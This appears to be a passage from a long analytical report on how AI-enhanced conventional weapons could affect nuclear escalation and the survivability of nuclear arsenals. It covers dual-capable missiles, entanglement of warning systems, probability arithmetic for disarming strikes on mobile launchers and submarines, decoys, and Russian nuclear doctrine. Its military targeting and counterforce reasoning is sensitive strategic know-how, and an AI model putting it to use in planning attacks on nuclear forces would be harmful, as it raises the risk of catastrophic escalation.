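Governments publicise weapons they want enemies to fear, as Putin did with Poseidon, but they have good reason to hide how their warning and command software works. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that each country's integration of AI into its military is "obviously a well-kept secret". The lack of public evidence for AI in NC3 is therefore only weak evidence that it is absent. Perimeter, for example, went into service in 1985 or 1986 by most accounts, but the public first learned about it in 1993.

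## How smarter weapons blur the line between conventional and nuclear

A country could keep AI out of its nuclear forces and still make nuclear war more likely by adding it to conventional weapons. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in 2025 that few people had studied this possibility. Conventional and nuclear forces often share missiles, satellites and command networks, so a better conventional weapon can make an opponent doubt that its own nuclear weapons are safe from attack.

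Most of the theory predates AI-guided weapons. It describes several mechanisms that rest on different assumptions, so a good objection to one may not apply to the others.

### Missiles that could carry either warhead

No radar or satellite can show whether a missile in flight carries a nuclear warhead. China's DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and Russia's Iskander launcher fires both nuclear and conventional missiles. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, writes in *Is It a Nuke?* (2020) that every Chinese, Russian and American aircraft with a nuclear role also has a conventional one.

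The usual fear is that a country will mistake an incoming conventional missile for a nuclear one and retaliate before it lands. This assumes that leaders would launch within minutes without knowing what kind of missile it was. Optimists say Russia would have no reason to rush, since a small attack could not destroy its ability to retaliate, but pessimists say such an attack might look like the start of a large one. *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (Kroenig and Massa, 2021) argues that most governments could not respond in time anyway. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour, detected 100 kilometres away, leaves six minutes to identify it, tell the leadership, decide, send the order and launch. Once the bombs had fallen, the government would know whether they were nuclear.

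Mistakes of this sort remain theoretical, but mistakes before launch have happened often. Acton thinks the latter are probably more dangerous because they can last for weeks and leave time for many responses short of nuclear war. In 1962 American intelligence noticed Soviet coastal-defence missiles in Cuba but took them for conventional ones. About 80 had nuclear warheads available, so American plans to invade the island seriously underestimated its defences. North Korea made the opposite mistake in 2017, if its statements were sincere, when it described flights by American B-1B bombers as nuclear drills. The B-1B had lost its nuclear role in 1994.

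Recognition software could help analysts tell nuclear launchers from conventional ones by tracking them for months and comparing their guards and support vehicles. But if the two versions look and behave alike, no detector can find a difference. Leaders who lack clear evidence tend to assume that a weapon is nuclear, which makes them careful about attacking it. Software that labels a launcher "conventional" with a confidence of 0.9 could remove that caution, even though leaders would know no more about the weapon than before.

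AI also weakens the six-minute objection. Kroenig and Massa concede that automated responses could make such a fast launch physically possible, but say that no nuclear power plans to use them. Faster warning and planning software would remove some of the delay even if no government automated its response. Weapons that choose their targets late in flight create another problem. Radar operators can predict where an ordinary ballistic missile will land, but until one of these weapons chose its target, they could not tell whether it would hit a barracks or a nuclear silo.

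### Shared radars, satellites and bases

Russia's early-warning radars watch for nuclear missiles and also track objects in space. In a conventional war, the United States might attack them to protect its satellites, according to *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018). Russia has a similar reason to attack American early-warning satellites, which also detect conventional missiles and help defend Europe against them. If Russia destroyed those satellites to get its conventional missiles through, Americans would think it was preparing for nuclear war, Acton says in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*.

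An attacker seeking a conventional advantage may also damage the opponent's nuclear command system. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) calls this an "incidental attack" and gives four reasons why the danger is growing, none of which depends on AI. Non-nuclear weapons can threaten more command and warning sites, nuclear forces depend more on dual-use equipment, the United States has cut back-up systems to save money, and all three major powers have conventional war plans that include attacks on command and warning sites.

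Acton and colleagues describe several ways in which such an attack could lead to escalation:

- A country that fears for its nuclear forces may move its missiles out of their garrisons or put bombers on alert. The opponent may mistake these precautions for preparations to attack.
- A country that loses warning satellites may wrongly conclude that a nuclear attack is about to begin.
- A country may expect no immediate nuclear attack but worry about losing the sensors it would need to find and destroy enemy missiles if the war later turned nuclear. It may then escalate while it still has them. This applies mainly to the United States, whose strategy includes such operations.

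AI could make incidental attacks more common by making the weapons cheaper and more numerous. It could also let the weapon rather than the commander choose which site to attack. A drone that searches for radars recognises them by shape or signal, which may not reveal that the defender uses a particular radar to watch for nuclear missiles. A commander who sends ten such drones into a region may learn only afterwards which radars they hit. At sea, Acton and colleagues expect navies to use uncrewed submarines more aggressively because they have no crew to lose. An opponent may be unable to tell whether these submarines are hunting its attack submarines or the ones that carry its nuclear missiles.

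Kroenig and Massa think the theory relies on a false choice between using nuclear weapons and losing them. A government that fears for its arsenal can also negotiate, surrender, retaliate with conventional weapons, hide its missile launchers or send its submarines to sea. If it launched first at a country with a secure second strike, it would probably bring about the attack it feared. They add that dual-capable missiles can be stabilising, because an attacker would have to destroy more targets to disarm its opponent.

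They argue convincingly that a vulnerable government would not calmly choose to start a nuclear war. Their argument is less convincing against the first item in the list above, because dispersing missiles is both one of their safer alternatives and one of the steps an opponent could misread. They also accept that alerts and delegated launch authority could plausibly cause accidents, but consider this a much narrower claim than the main theory.

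They cite the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan as evidence that dual-capable systems have never led to nuclear escalation. This record is reassuring but too short to rule out a serious risk. If there had been 30 comparable crises, each with an independent 5% chance of nuclear use, there would still have been about a 21% chance that none would have led to nuclear use.

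The theorists have no better way to measure the risk. They can show that a path from a damaged satellite to a nuclear launch is possible, but not how often events would follow it. Acton himself considers the likelihood extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to estimate. Suppose such a path has five steps. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether each step has a 50% or an 80% chance of following from the one before, and the chance of the whole path would be 3% on the first estimate and 33% on the second.

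### What a defender can infer from a damaged radar

Suppose two nuclear powers are fighting a conventional war, and one of them puts the chance of a coming nuclear attack at 1%. Something then destroys one of its early-warning radars. That country believes an enemy preparing a nuclear attack would hit such a radar 90% of the time, and an enemy fighting a purely conventional campaign 20% of the time.

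Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.3%.

After the hit, the defender considers a nuclear attack more than four times as likely as before, although the conventional explanation is still far more probable.

If cheap drones make such hits so common that 80% of conventional campaigns include one, the same calculation gives only about 1.1%. The defender has learned almost nothing from the hit and has little reason to put its forces on alert. Acton makes a similar point when he recommends teaching officials that attacks on dual-use systems may have conventional motives. Leaders who know this are less likely to overreact.

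But the defender would reach the same 1.1% estimate even if a nuclear attack really were coming. A strike on a radar, which once gave useful warning, would now look like an ordinary part of the war, and an attacker could exploit this by hitting radars regularly for weeks before a nuclear attack. The defender would also have lost one of the instruments it needs to check whether an attack is coming.

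Restraint has the reverse effect. If both sides usually spared warning radars, so that only 2% of conventional campaigns included a hit on one, a single hit would raise the probability to about 31%. Hits would be rarer but much more alarming, even if a drone had mistaken an early-warning radar for an air-defence radar.

The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. In a worse crisis, where the defender starts at 10%, the original hit rates would raise its estimate to 33%. No government has good data for any of these numbers, so the example shows which way beliefs should move but not how worried a real government would be.

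### Targeting software and data that serve both missions

Conventional and nuclear planners drew on the same satellite photographs and intelligence reports long before they had AI. Software makes this sharing easier to do and harder for an opponent to observe. If an army has trained a model to find mobile air-defence launchers, it can train the model to find nuclear launchers too by supplying more labelled images, using the same satellites, maps and computers. An opponent can count bombers at a base but can't see which objects a model has been trained to find, so it may assume that any good system for finding launchers also threatens its nuclear forces.

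This mechanism works only if the opponent knows or suspects that such a system exists. A separate danger arises inside the owner's armed forces. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan et al., 2025) identifies warning, targeting and decision support as the main uses that people discuss for AI in nuclear command. Conventional forces want AI for the same tasks. If both staffs rely on the same model, one error can reach both, and the nuclear staff may treat the conventional staff's report as independent confirmation.

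SIPRI recommends that operators compare information from several sources and systems. As with the two sensors searching for missile launchers, this helps little unless the systems' errors are independent. Systems that share a model or training data will tend to make the same mistakes, and officers may not know which systems those are.

Shared servers also make cyber espionage more dangerous. Acton and colleagues warn that a defender may mistake code that only collects intelligence for code meant to do damage. A spy looking for an enemy's conventional target list could seem to be sabotaging its nuclear planning if the same computers handled both.

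There is little public evidence that any country shares targeting models in this way, although American and Russian plans to connect conventional and nuclear command systems make it plausible. Secrecy rules may already keep the models apart. Governments could also separate them fairly cheaply, since running a second model costs far less than launching a second set of satellites.

### Conventional weapons that do jobs once reserved for nuclear ones

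Early long-range missiles missed by so much that only a nuclear warhead made them useful. In 1961 American intelligence estimated that half of Soviet SS-1B missiles would land within 900 metres of their aim point. Acton calculates that one aimed at a building the size of the Pentagon would have had about a 5% chance of hitting it.

If *c* is this measure of accuracy, the chance of landing within a distance *r* of the aim point is approximately

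1 − 0.5^((*r*/*c*)²).

If a missile accurate to 900 metres hits a target 5% of the time, one accurate to 250 metres hits it about 50% of the time, and one accurate to 90 metres hits it over 99% of the time. The distance at which a blast can destroy something grows only with the cube root of its energy, so a warhead a thousand times weaker has to land about ten times closer. Against many targets, better guidance can therefore make up for a much smaller explosion.

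Inertial guidance, satellite navigation and map-matching produced most of this improvement without modern AI. With learned recognition, a weapon can also find a target that has moved, choose a weak point on it and continue when jamming blocks satellite signals. Coordination lets many small weapons attack different parts of the same site. Su and colleagues think such weapons could let even countries without nuclear weapons disrupt a nuclear power's strategic systems.

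A country that can destroy a command post with conventional weapons has less reason to use a nuclear one, so smarter conventional weapons could make nuclear war less likely. But the country that loses the command post may see little difference between a conventional attack and a nuclear one, especially if its own conventional forces are too weak to respond in kind. Precise conventional weapons also cannot fully replace nuclear ones, because they do not produce radiation or destroy a whole city in seconds. Destroying a nuclear arsenal, which the next section examines, is much harder than destroying a command post.

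### Are armed swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drones and unconventional weapons, argues that some armed, fully autonomous drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction. His reasons are that they could harm many people and cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians.

Neither feature alone makes something a weapon of mass destruction. Artillery has killed enormous numbers of people, and landmines can't recognise civilians, but governments treat both as conventional weapons. A United Nations commission set the usual standard in 1948, when its definition of weapons of mass destruction included future weapons with destructive effects comparable to those of atomic, chemical or biological weapons. Kallenborn's case therefore depends mostly on the scale of destruction.

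Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke doubt, on grounds of cost and feasibility, that swarms could cause harm on a catastrophic scale. Ukraine's experience supports their doubt. Its entire army, using all kinds of weapons, took a month to carry out the roughly 33,000 strikes on Russian personnel that Ukraine confirmed in September 2026. A nuclear warhead can cause more casualties in seconds. An attacker with a swarm would have to build, transport and launch a huge number of drones, and the defender could jam them, shoot them down or move people to shelter while the attack was under way.

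The cost objection is getting weaker, since Russia has built simple attack drones for a few hundred dollars each. Supervision is a harder limit to overcome. If each proposed target takes 30 seconds to review, as in the earlier calculation, a swarm of 200,000 drones would need at least 10,000 reviewers. Full autonomy would remove that limit, which is the best reason to take Kallenborn's argument seriously. There is no public evidence that anyone has a swarm this large, so for now the label describes a possible future weapon.

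Several countries reserve the right to answer weapons of mass destruction with nuclear ones. If governments classify drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction to discourage their use, they might also give a nuclear power a legal-sounding reason to respond to drones with a nuclear weapon.

### Nuclear threats against non-nuclear attacks

President Putin approved Russia's current nuclear doctrine, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), on 19 November 2024. In a translation by the US Naval War College's Russia Maritime Studies Institute (2024), nuclear deterrence means preventing "aggression" against Russia or its allies, which is broader than preventing nuclear attack.

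Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened "the very existence of the state". According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, the revised doctrine requires only a "critical threat" to the "sovereignty and territorial integrity" of Russia or Belarus. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* (Kacprzyk, 2024) has "or" instead of "and", and the Russian text has "and (or)". The difference matters because an enemy could seize a border district without endangering the Russian state.

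Two other conditions bear directly on cognified weapons. The first, which Russia kept from 2020, covers attacks on critical infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. This could include a warning radar, even if the attacker wanted to destroy it for conventional reasons. The second is new, and Harvard's Belfer Center describes it as reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or other aerial weapons that cross Russia's border. Russia has not said how many weapons would count as massive, and none of them needs to carry a nuclear warhead or to have hit anything.

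American policy is less specific. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review says that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances" to defend its vital interests or those of its allies and partners. It says the weapons' fundamental role is to deter nuclear attack, but that they are also meant to deter a narrow range of other attacks with strategic effects. The 2018 review was more explicit, threatening a possible nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems. Acton considered that threat disproportionate and thought opponents might dismiss it as bluster.

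In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said he was reviewing the guidance on nuclear use to give the president more options. According to Newsbomb's Greek summary of a *Washington Times* report, these options include tactical nuclear weapons for a regional war, but official policy on when to use nuclear weapons had not changed. China, by contrast, has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, though some foreign officials doubt it would keep that promise if its nuclear forces came under conventional attack.

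Nuclear threats to deter conventional attack are much older than AI. During the Cold War, NATO openly planned to use nuclear weapons if it could not stop a Soviet invasion by other means. Cheap drones with automatic navigation now let a country without nuclear weapons send large numbers of aircraft across a nuclear power's border. SIPRI links Russia's explicit mention of drones to the growing number of Ukrainian drone attacks.

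Meeting a published condition does not automatically trigger nuclear use, however. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, describes the 2024 revision as an attempt to frighten NATO countries out of supporting Ukraine, and says it did not mean nuclear use in that war had become more likely. Large groups of Ukrainian drones have crossed the border since then without a nuclear response.

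Ukraine and its allies may reasonably conclude that Russia will tolerate more than its doctrine implies, but this evidence concerns particular numbers of drones and particular targets. Russia might tolerate a thousand drones heading for oil depots but react very differently to a hundred approaching a missile field. If the drones chose their targets after crossing the border, Russian commanders could not tell from the flight paths which kind of attack they faced.

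## Whether smarter conventional weapons could destroy a nuclear arsenal

A disarming strike destroys so many of an opponent's nuclear weapons that the opponent can't retaliate effectively. For decades, most strategists thought this would take a nuclear attack. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review* describes a newer fear that a government might attempt a disarming strike with conventional weapons, gambling that the victim would hesitate to answer with nuclear ones. Ludvik (2017) writes in *Article Review 88* that governments that considered attacking a rival's arsenal in past crises tended to prefer conventional weapons. But no crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power capable of disarming it has ended in such an attack.

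### Missile silos

*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by the American political scientists Lieber and Press, makes the best-known case that nuclear arsenals are becoming vulnerable. Lieber and Press argue that states have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and owning many of them. More accurate missiles now threaten hardened weapons, better sensors threaten hidden ones, and arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War.

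In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's Belfer Center brief based on their article, puts the chance today at about 90%. Inside Science, reporting on the research before publication, gave 80%. Firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would leave 20 silos if the chance is 90%, or 40 if it is 80%. Firing two at each would leave 2 or 8, if failures were independent. Attackers used to have trouble sending a second warhead at the same silo, because the explosion of one that missed could destroy or deflect the next. Ludvik explains that accurate warheads remove this problem.

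These figures are for nuclear warheads. Lieber and Press say that conventional weapons could now destroy some of the same targets, and Ludvik thinks they may eventually threaten arsenals more than improved nuclear weapons do. AI adds fairly little against a silo because planners already know where it is, but it could help much more against weapons that move.

### The arithmetic of destroying everything

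Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same chance *p* of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 20 is *p*²⁰, and the average number of survivors is 20(1 − *p*).

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 20 | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.3% | 5 |
| 90% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 |
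| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |

An attacker needs about a 99.5% chance of destroying each launcher to have a 90% chance of destroying them all. That still leaves a 10% chance that at least one launcher survives and could fire at a city.

Independence is the weakest assumption here, because the same satellites, software and intelligence would guide every attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the defender has a new camouflage net that hides every launcher from the attacker's recognition software, and that otherwise the attack destroys them all. Each launcher still has a 90% chance of being destroyed, and the average number of survivors is still two. But the chance of destroying all 20 rises from 12% to 90%, and the chance that all 20 survive rises from practically zero to 10%. A shared error can therefore make an attack look more attractive and its failure much worse.

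The attacker may also not know about the error. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, describe an experimental US Air Force program that learned to recognise a missile seen at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right 25% of the time, but its own estimate of its success rate was 90%. If recognition were the only step that could fail, a commander who trusted that estimate would expect two of the 20 launchers to survive, but 15 would actually survive.

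*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, describes an optimistic school which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect. If so, almost no government that had a choice would attack with a 36% chance of destroying every weapon, but one that expected a nuclear attack within the hour might.

### The steps of an attack

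An attacker has to complete a chain of steps for every launcher, and AI could help more with some than with others:

- Find: notice an object that might be a launcher. Software can search far more satellite images than analysts could.
- Identify: tell the launcher from a truck or a decoy. Recognition software does this directly, but false alarms can easily outnumber real launchers.
- Follow: keep track of it until a weapon arrives. Software can learn a unit's habits and predict where to look after a gap in coverage.
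- Reach: get a weapon there in time, past any defences. AI can help with navigation and route planning, but it can't make a slow drone fast.
- Destroy: hit the launcher itself. Terminal guidance helps here, and a swarm could share out the targets.
- Confirm: check the result, so that the attacker can strike again if necessary. Software can quickly compare images from before and after.

An attacker needs about a 98% chance of success at each of the first five steps to have a 90% chance of destroying each launcher. Confirmation allows a second attempt if the first fails. If the second attempt also had a 90% chance of success, independent of why the first failed, the overall chance would rise to 99%. But if the software mistook a decoy for the launcher, it could report success after the first attack, and the attacker would not order a second.

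### Mobile missiles

A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 20 kilometres in either direction in half an hour, so it could be anywhere along 40 kilometres of road. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and cruise missiles could take hours to reach targets inside Russia or China. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attacker could cover the launcher's possible positions with several to a dozen nuclear warheads if it had to stay on one road, but would need at least several dozen if the launcher could use other roads or drive across country.

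A conventional attacker can't bombard every stretch of road where a mobile launcher might be. If a warhead destroys any launcher within 50 metres, it covers 100 metres of road, so 40 kilometres would take 400 warheads. The weapon must instead receive new coordinates in flight or search for the launcher itself. Sending coordinates gives the defender a radio link to jam or hijack, and this danger is why the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive information after launch. Searching would require an autonomous weapon, which would first have to cross a great deal of defended territory or be launched from nearby, as Ukraine's drones were in Operation Spider's Web.

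Satellites are getting cheaper and make the search easier, but watching an area most of the time still takes many of them. Ordinary cameras can photograph the ground only in daylight and without much cloud, which is about 30% of the time over land. Radar works at night and through cloud. In 2007, the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites that would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. It could have imaged a given area in useful detail only 20% to 40% of the time, and raising that to 75% would have taken 88 satellites.

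Small radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each, compared with about $1 billion for each additional satellite in that study. But Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each small satellite can survey only roughly a hundredth of the area. A hundred of them would cost $500 million to $1 billion, so the price of surveying the same area has fallen by half at most, not counting inflation or launch costs. A large group would still pass over more often and be harder for the defender to destroy.

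Besides satellites, American intelligence used intercepted radio signals to find Soviet mobile missile launchers. Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that most analysts underestimate what American intelligence achieved against these missiles. A launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, all of which might use their radios. Intercepted signals located a transmitter only to within several kilometres, but years of listening could reveal which sites a unit used and what its codes for them meant. The terrain also kept vehicles of over 100 tons off many roads. In the mid-1980s, the United States aimed to be able to destroy at least 50% to 75% of the mobile force. If there were 20 launchers, destroying 75% would leave five, so this goal fell far short of disarming the Soviet Union.

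The usual counter-example is the 1991 Gulf War. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that coalition aircraft flew some 2,400 sorties over suspected launch areas for Iraq's Scud missiles. Their crews saw 42 of 88 launches, got close enough to attack eight times, and had no confirmed kills. Long and Green consider the comparison misleading. The coalition had not mapped the launch sites beforehand, and Iraqi crews received orders by landline and courier. A nuclear force that might need to fire quickly could hardly rely on those methods. The Scud launchers were also much smaller than those for intercontinental missiles.

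Another of their reasons is that aircraft with conventional bombs need a much more exact target position than nuclear missiles do. The Scud hunt is therefore a poor guide to a nuclear attack, but a better guide to a conventional one. Loitering munitions would have helped the hunt because they could have waited near the roads instead of arriving after the launcher had left.

Such an attack is most likely to succeed against North Korea, which is small and has few roads suitable for mobile launchers. Lieber and Press modelled how much of its road network modern sensors could watch, but Ludvik points out that they concede in a footnote that the result doesn't apply to countries as big as Russia or China. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) still judges North Korea's mobile launchers highly survivable once they have left for the field, so an attacker would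 want to strike before then. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), by the strategist Paul Bracken, claims more broadly that the United States and others are increasingly able to attack mobile nuclear forces. That is probably true, but destroying more launchers is much easier than destroying all of them, and nothing public suggests that any country could destroy all of Russia's or China's with conventional weapons.

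### Submarines and transparent oceans

An attack submarine that is following a missile submarine can sink it with a conventional torpedo. The difficulty is finding the missile submarine and staying with it.

The United States often managed to track Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. Sound in the ocean bends towards the depth at which it travels slowest, so it can stay trapped in one layer for hundreds of miles. An American network of underwater microphones called SOSUS listened to this layer. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines carrying them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. SOSUS gave the American navy a submarine's rough position, and the navy then used its own submarines or aircraft to find and follow it. The Americans followed so closely that they collided with Soviet submarines at least three times in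 1970 alone, according to Long and Green.

Longer-range missiles then let Soviet submarines stay near home. SOSUS was much less useful in the shallow water there, and Soviet ships could protect the submarines. American submarines could still try to follow them from port, and the US Navy added mobile listening equipment. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled feeling "very comfortable" that it could do serious damage to the Soviet missile submarines at short notice, though it never had to try.

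Radar satellites probably won't reveal submarines by the waves they leave on the surface, although some people expect them to. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a shallow, fast submarine makes waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a satellite might detect if operators already knew where to point it. Searching the open ocean requires a coarser radar mode that would probably miss these waves. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable waves, so AI would have no signal to recognise.

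Underwater drones are a more plausible threat. A submarine that escapes its pursuer and travels at 5 knots could be anywhere within 120 nautical miles a day later, an area of about 155,000 square kilometres. If each drone could detect it from 5 kilometres away, searching that area all at once would take about 2,000 drones. Far fewer would be needed to wait outside a port, but they would have to keep up with the submarine after it left. To disarm a country, the drones would need to follow every submarine at the same time.

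Snyder and Pelopidas, in *Correspondence* (2019), object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. Ludvik makes a similar criticism. Current data on submarines and the means of hunting them are secret, so Lieber and Press had to rely on the Soviet experience, which shows that submarines can be vulnerable but not how vulnerable they are now. Public evidence suggests that submarines will not soon become easy to find. But a country with only one or two submarines at sea has less margin for losses than one with many, because losing a boat means losing all the missiles on it.

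### How defenders can use AI

Edward Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that AI could have a huge effect on deterrence even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable. He thinks it may help the side hiding its forces more than the side searching for them. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his idea as AI acting as a "fog of war machine". Karadeniz (2025), in a review of the book, explains that such a machine would deceive an adversary by combining deepfakes, false signals and tricks against radar.

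In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, the computer security expert Herbert Lin (2025) explains Geist's reasoning in detail. According to Lin, the attacker's first problem is that some of its data will be wrong, perhaps because the defender planted it. More data can't fully solve this, because the attacker needs a theory about which data to ignore, and any data that might support the theory could also be false.

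The second problem is the amount of computing required. Each new sensor reading can rule out some possible pictures of the battlefield, but the attacker has to check it against everything else it knows. In the worst case, the computing needed grows faster than anyone can add computers, and the answer is useless if the launchers move before it arrives.

Lin accepts that the worst case may seldom arise and that an approximate answer is often good enough. The argument from complexity is therefore weaker than the one from deception, at least for a few launchers on known roads. But the two arguments support each other, because a clever defender will try to create the situations that are hardest to work out.

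Decoys could be an inexpensive defence. If the defender places 60 convincing decoys among its 20 launchers, an attacker with 40 perfect weapons can hit only half the objects, and on average 10 launchers will survive. Disguising launchers as something common may work even better. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. If 20 of these were among 200,000 real lorries, a detector with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% would wrongly flag 200 real lorries. Defenders can also broadcast fake radio traffic, which Fetter and Sankaran think generative AI could make hard to distinguish from real traffic.

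A defender also has the advantage of knowing its own forces. It can build a copy of the attacker's likely detection system and test its disguises against it, while the attacker has to guess. Fetter and Sankaran add that a country may not show all its countermeasures in peacetime exercises, and a nuclear crisis would leave the attacker no time to learn about the others.

Deception has limits. A defender can't test its disguises against a source of intelligence it doesn't know about. The United States, for example, reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in two seas and learned a great deal about how Soviet submarines patrolled. Secret deception can also protect the weapons without preventing a war. If an attacker believes it can destroy 90% of the launchers when it can destroy only 25%, most of the arsenal will survive, but deterrence may already have failed. A defender may do better by revealing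 that it uses decoys while concealing which launchers are decoys.

A simpler way to protect an arsenal is to add weapons. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher has a 36% chance of destroying all of them if there are 20, but less than a 5% chance if there are 60. This is why Lieber and Press think that further cuts in nuclear arsenals could be dangerous, though larger arsenals would give the other side a reason to expand too. A country can also spread its weapons among different kinds of base, so that one overlooked weakness is less likely to expose them all. North Korea began putting nuclear cruise missiles on ships in 2023, is slowly developing missile submarines, and gave its air force a nuclear role in November 2025.

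Conventional forces face the same problem. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) describes doubts that American mobile missile launchers could survive a war with China, and suggests that countering surveillance may be crucial.

### Left-of-launch operations and missile defence

A left-of-launch operation, named for the part of a timeline before launch, disables a missile before it takes off, for example by corrupting its software or blocking the order to fire. Missile defence tries to shoot down the missiles that still take off. Both multiply the effect of a disarming strike, because they only have to stop the missiles that survive it.

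If an attack has a 90% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, it has a 12% chance of destroying them all. If interceptors also stop half of the missiles fired by the surviving launchers, the chance that nothing gets through rises to 36%. If the attacker also has a 50% chance of blocking every launch order, it rises to about 68%, although the strike is no more likely to destroy each launcher than before. These odds would look tempting to some leaders, and the victim would have good reason to fear them.

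The second multiplier is much less dependable than it looks, because it would tend to work completely or not at all. Long and Green relay a claim that American intelligence once found a weakness that would have let it block Soviet commanders' orders to their missiles, submarines and aircraft. The Soviet Union apparently fixed the weakness later. An attacker can't test such a method on the real network without risking its discovery, and commanders who already have authority to fire don't need an order. Cutting Russia's communications might even help trigger Perimeter.

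AI could lengthen the time available for these operations by spotting preparations for launch. The US military has researched using machine learning to search satellite images and other data for such preparations in North Korea and elsewhere. Fetter and Sankaran point out that the main American missile defences for large areas can't hit anything below an altitude of about 100 kilometres, while hypersonic gliders fly at 40 to 50. This is probably why Russia and China want the gliders, which would restore some of the confidence that the multipliers take away.

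### What fear can do by itself

A government decides based on what it believes about its arsenal. If nearly all of its 20 launchers would survive an attack, but it thinks only two would, it has the same reason to fire early as a government whose launchers really are vulnerable.

One response is launch on warning, or firing after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's weapons arrive. This makes the missiles' survival less important, but it leaves very little time to detect a false alarm. Fetter and Sankaran analyze the timing of a Russian attack on American silos in North Dakota. The United States requires both satellites and radar to confirm the attack, and the president has to decide at least nine minutes before impact. This leaves about 14 minutes after radar confirmation if the warheads are ballistic, but at most two if they are on hypersonic gliders, which radar detects later.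 Fetter and Sankaran suggest that the United States might respond by dropping the radar requirement, which would gain time but give up an independent check.

Launch on warning is also badly suited to drone attacks, because a drone released a few kilometres from a missile base doesn't give off the heat that early-warning satellites detect. A state that fears such drones may keep its launchers out in the field, raise their alert level, or let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. Each measure makes the arsenal harder to destroy but puts more armed weapons on the move or enables more people to start a nuclear war.

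The *Introduction* also lists lower thresholds for nuclear use and more planning for pre-emption as possible responses. Defense Priorities, another American think tank, reports that some observers think smaller nuclear states have reason to use their weapons early and on a large scale, before they lose them. The incentive is real, but Kroenig and Massa's objection to the "use them or lose them" choice applies here too, so these states are more likely to raise their alert levels than to launch a deliberate first strike.

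### Secret inputs

The facts that matter most to this question are secret. They include how far away each navy can hear the other's submarines, how often launcher crews use their radios and who can read their codes, how many decoys a country has, which networks its rivals have already entered, and how well interceptors work against realistic targets. Even the Cold War record is incomplete. A declassified history by the US National Security Agency has two pages on the hunt for mobile missiles, but censors removed all the text from them.

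Better access would not entirely solve the problem. Raising the chance of destroying each launcher from 90% to 99% raises the chance of a disarming strike from 12% to 82%. To be 95% confident that the chance per launcher was at least 99%, an attacker would need about 300 independent trials without a failure. No country can run these trials against another's launchers, and trials on its own test range would leave out the enemy's decoys.

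## Conventional attacks on the strategic forces of nuclear-armed states

In recent years, conventional weapons have hit Russian warning radars, Russian nuclear-capable bombers and a Pakistani air base close to a nuclear headquarters, and none of these attacks led to nuclear use. The attacks partly test the theories about entanglement, although AI's role in them was small or unproven.

### The radars at Armavir and Orsk

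In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian radar sites used to detect nuclear missiles. According to *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024), satellite images showed damage to at least one of the two radars at Armavir, near the Black Sea. The second site, at Orsk, is about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Images showed signs of fire around it but no damage to the radar.

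Published accounts mention no AI in the drones. They had little need for it, because a radar building stays in one place for decades and a drone can reach it by flying to fixed coordinates. The distance to Orsk suggests that the drone navigated by itself for much of the way, but it isn't evidence that the drone recognised anything when it arrived.

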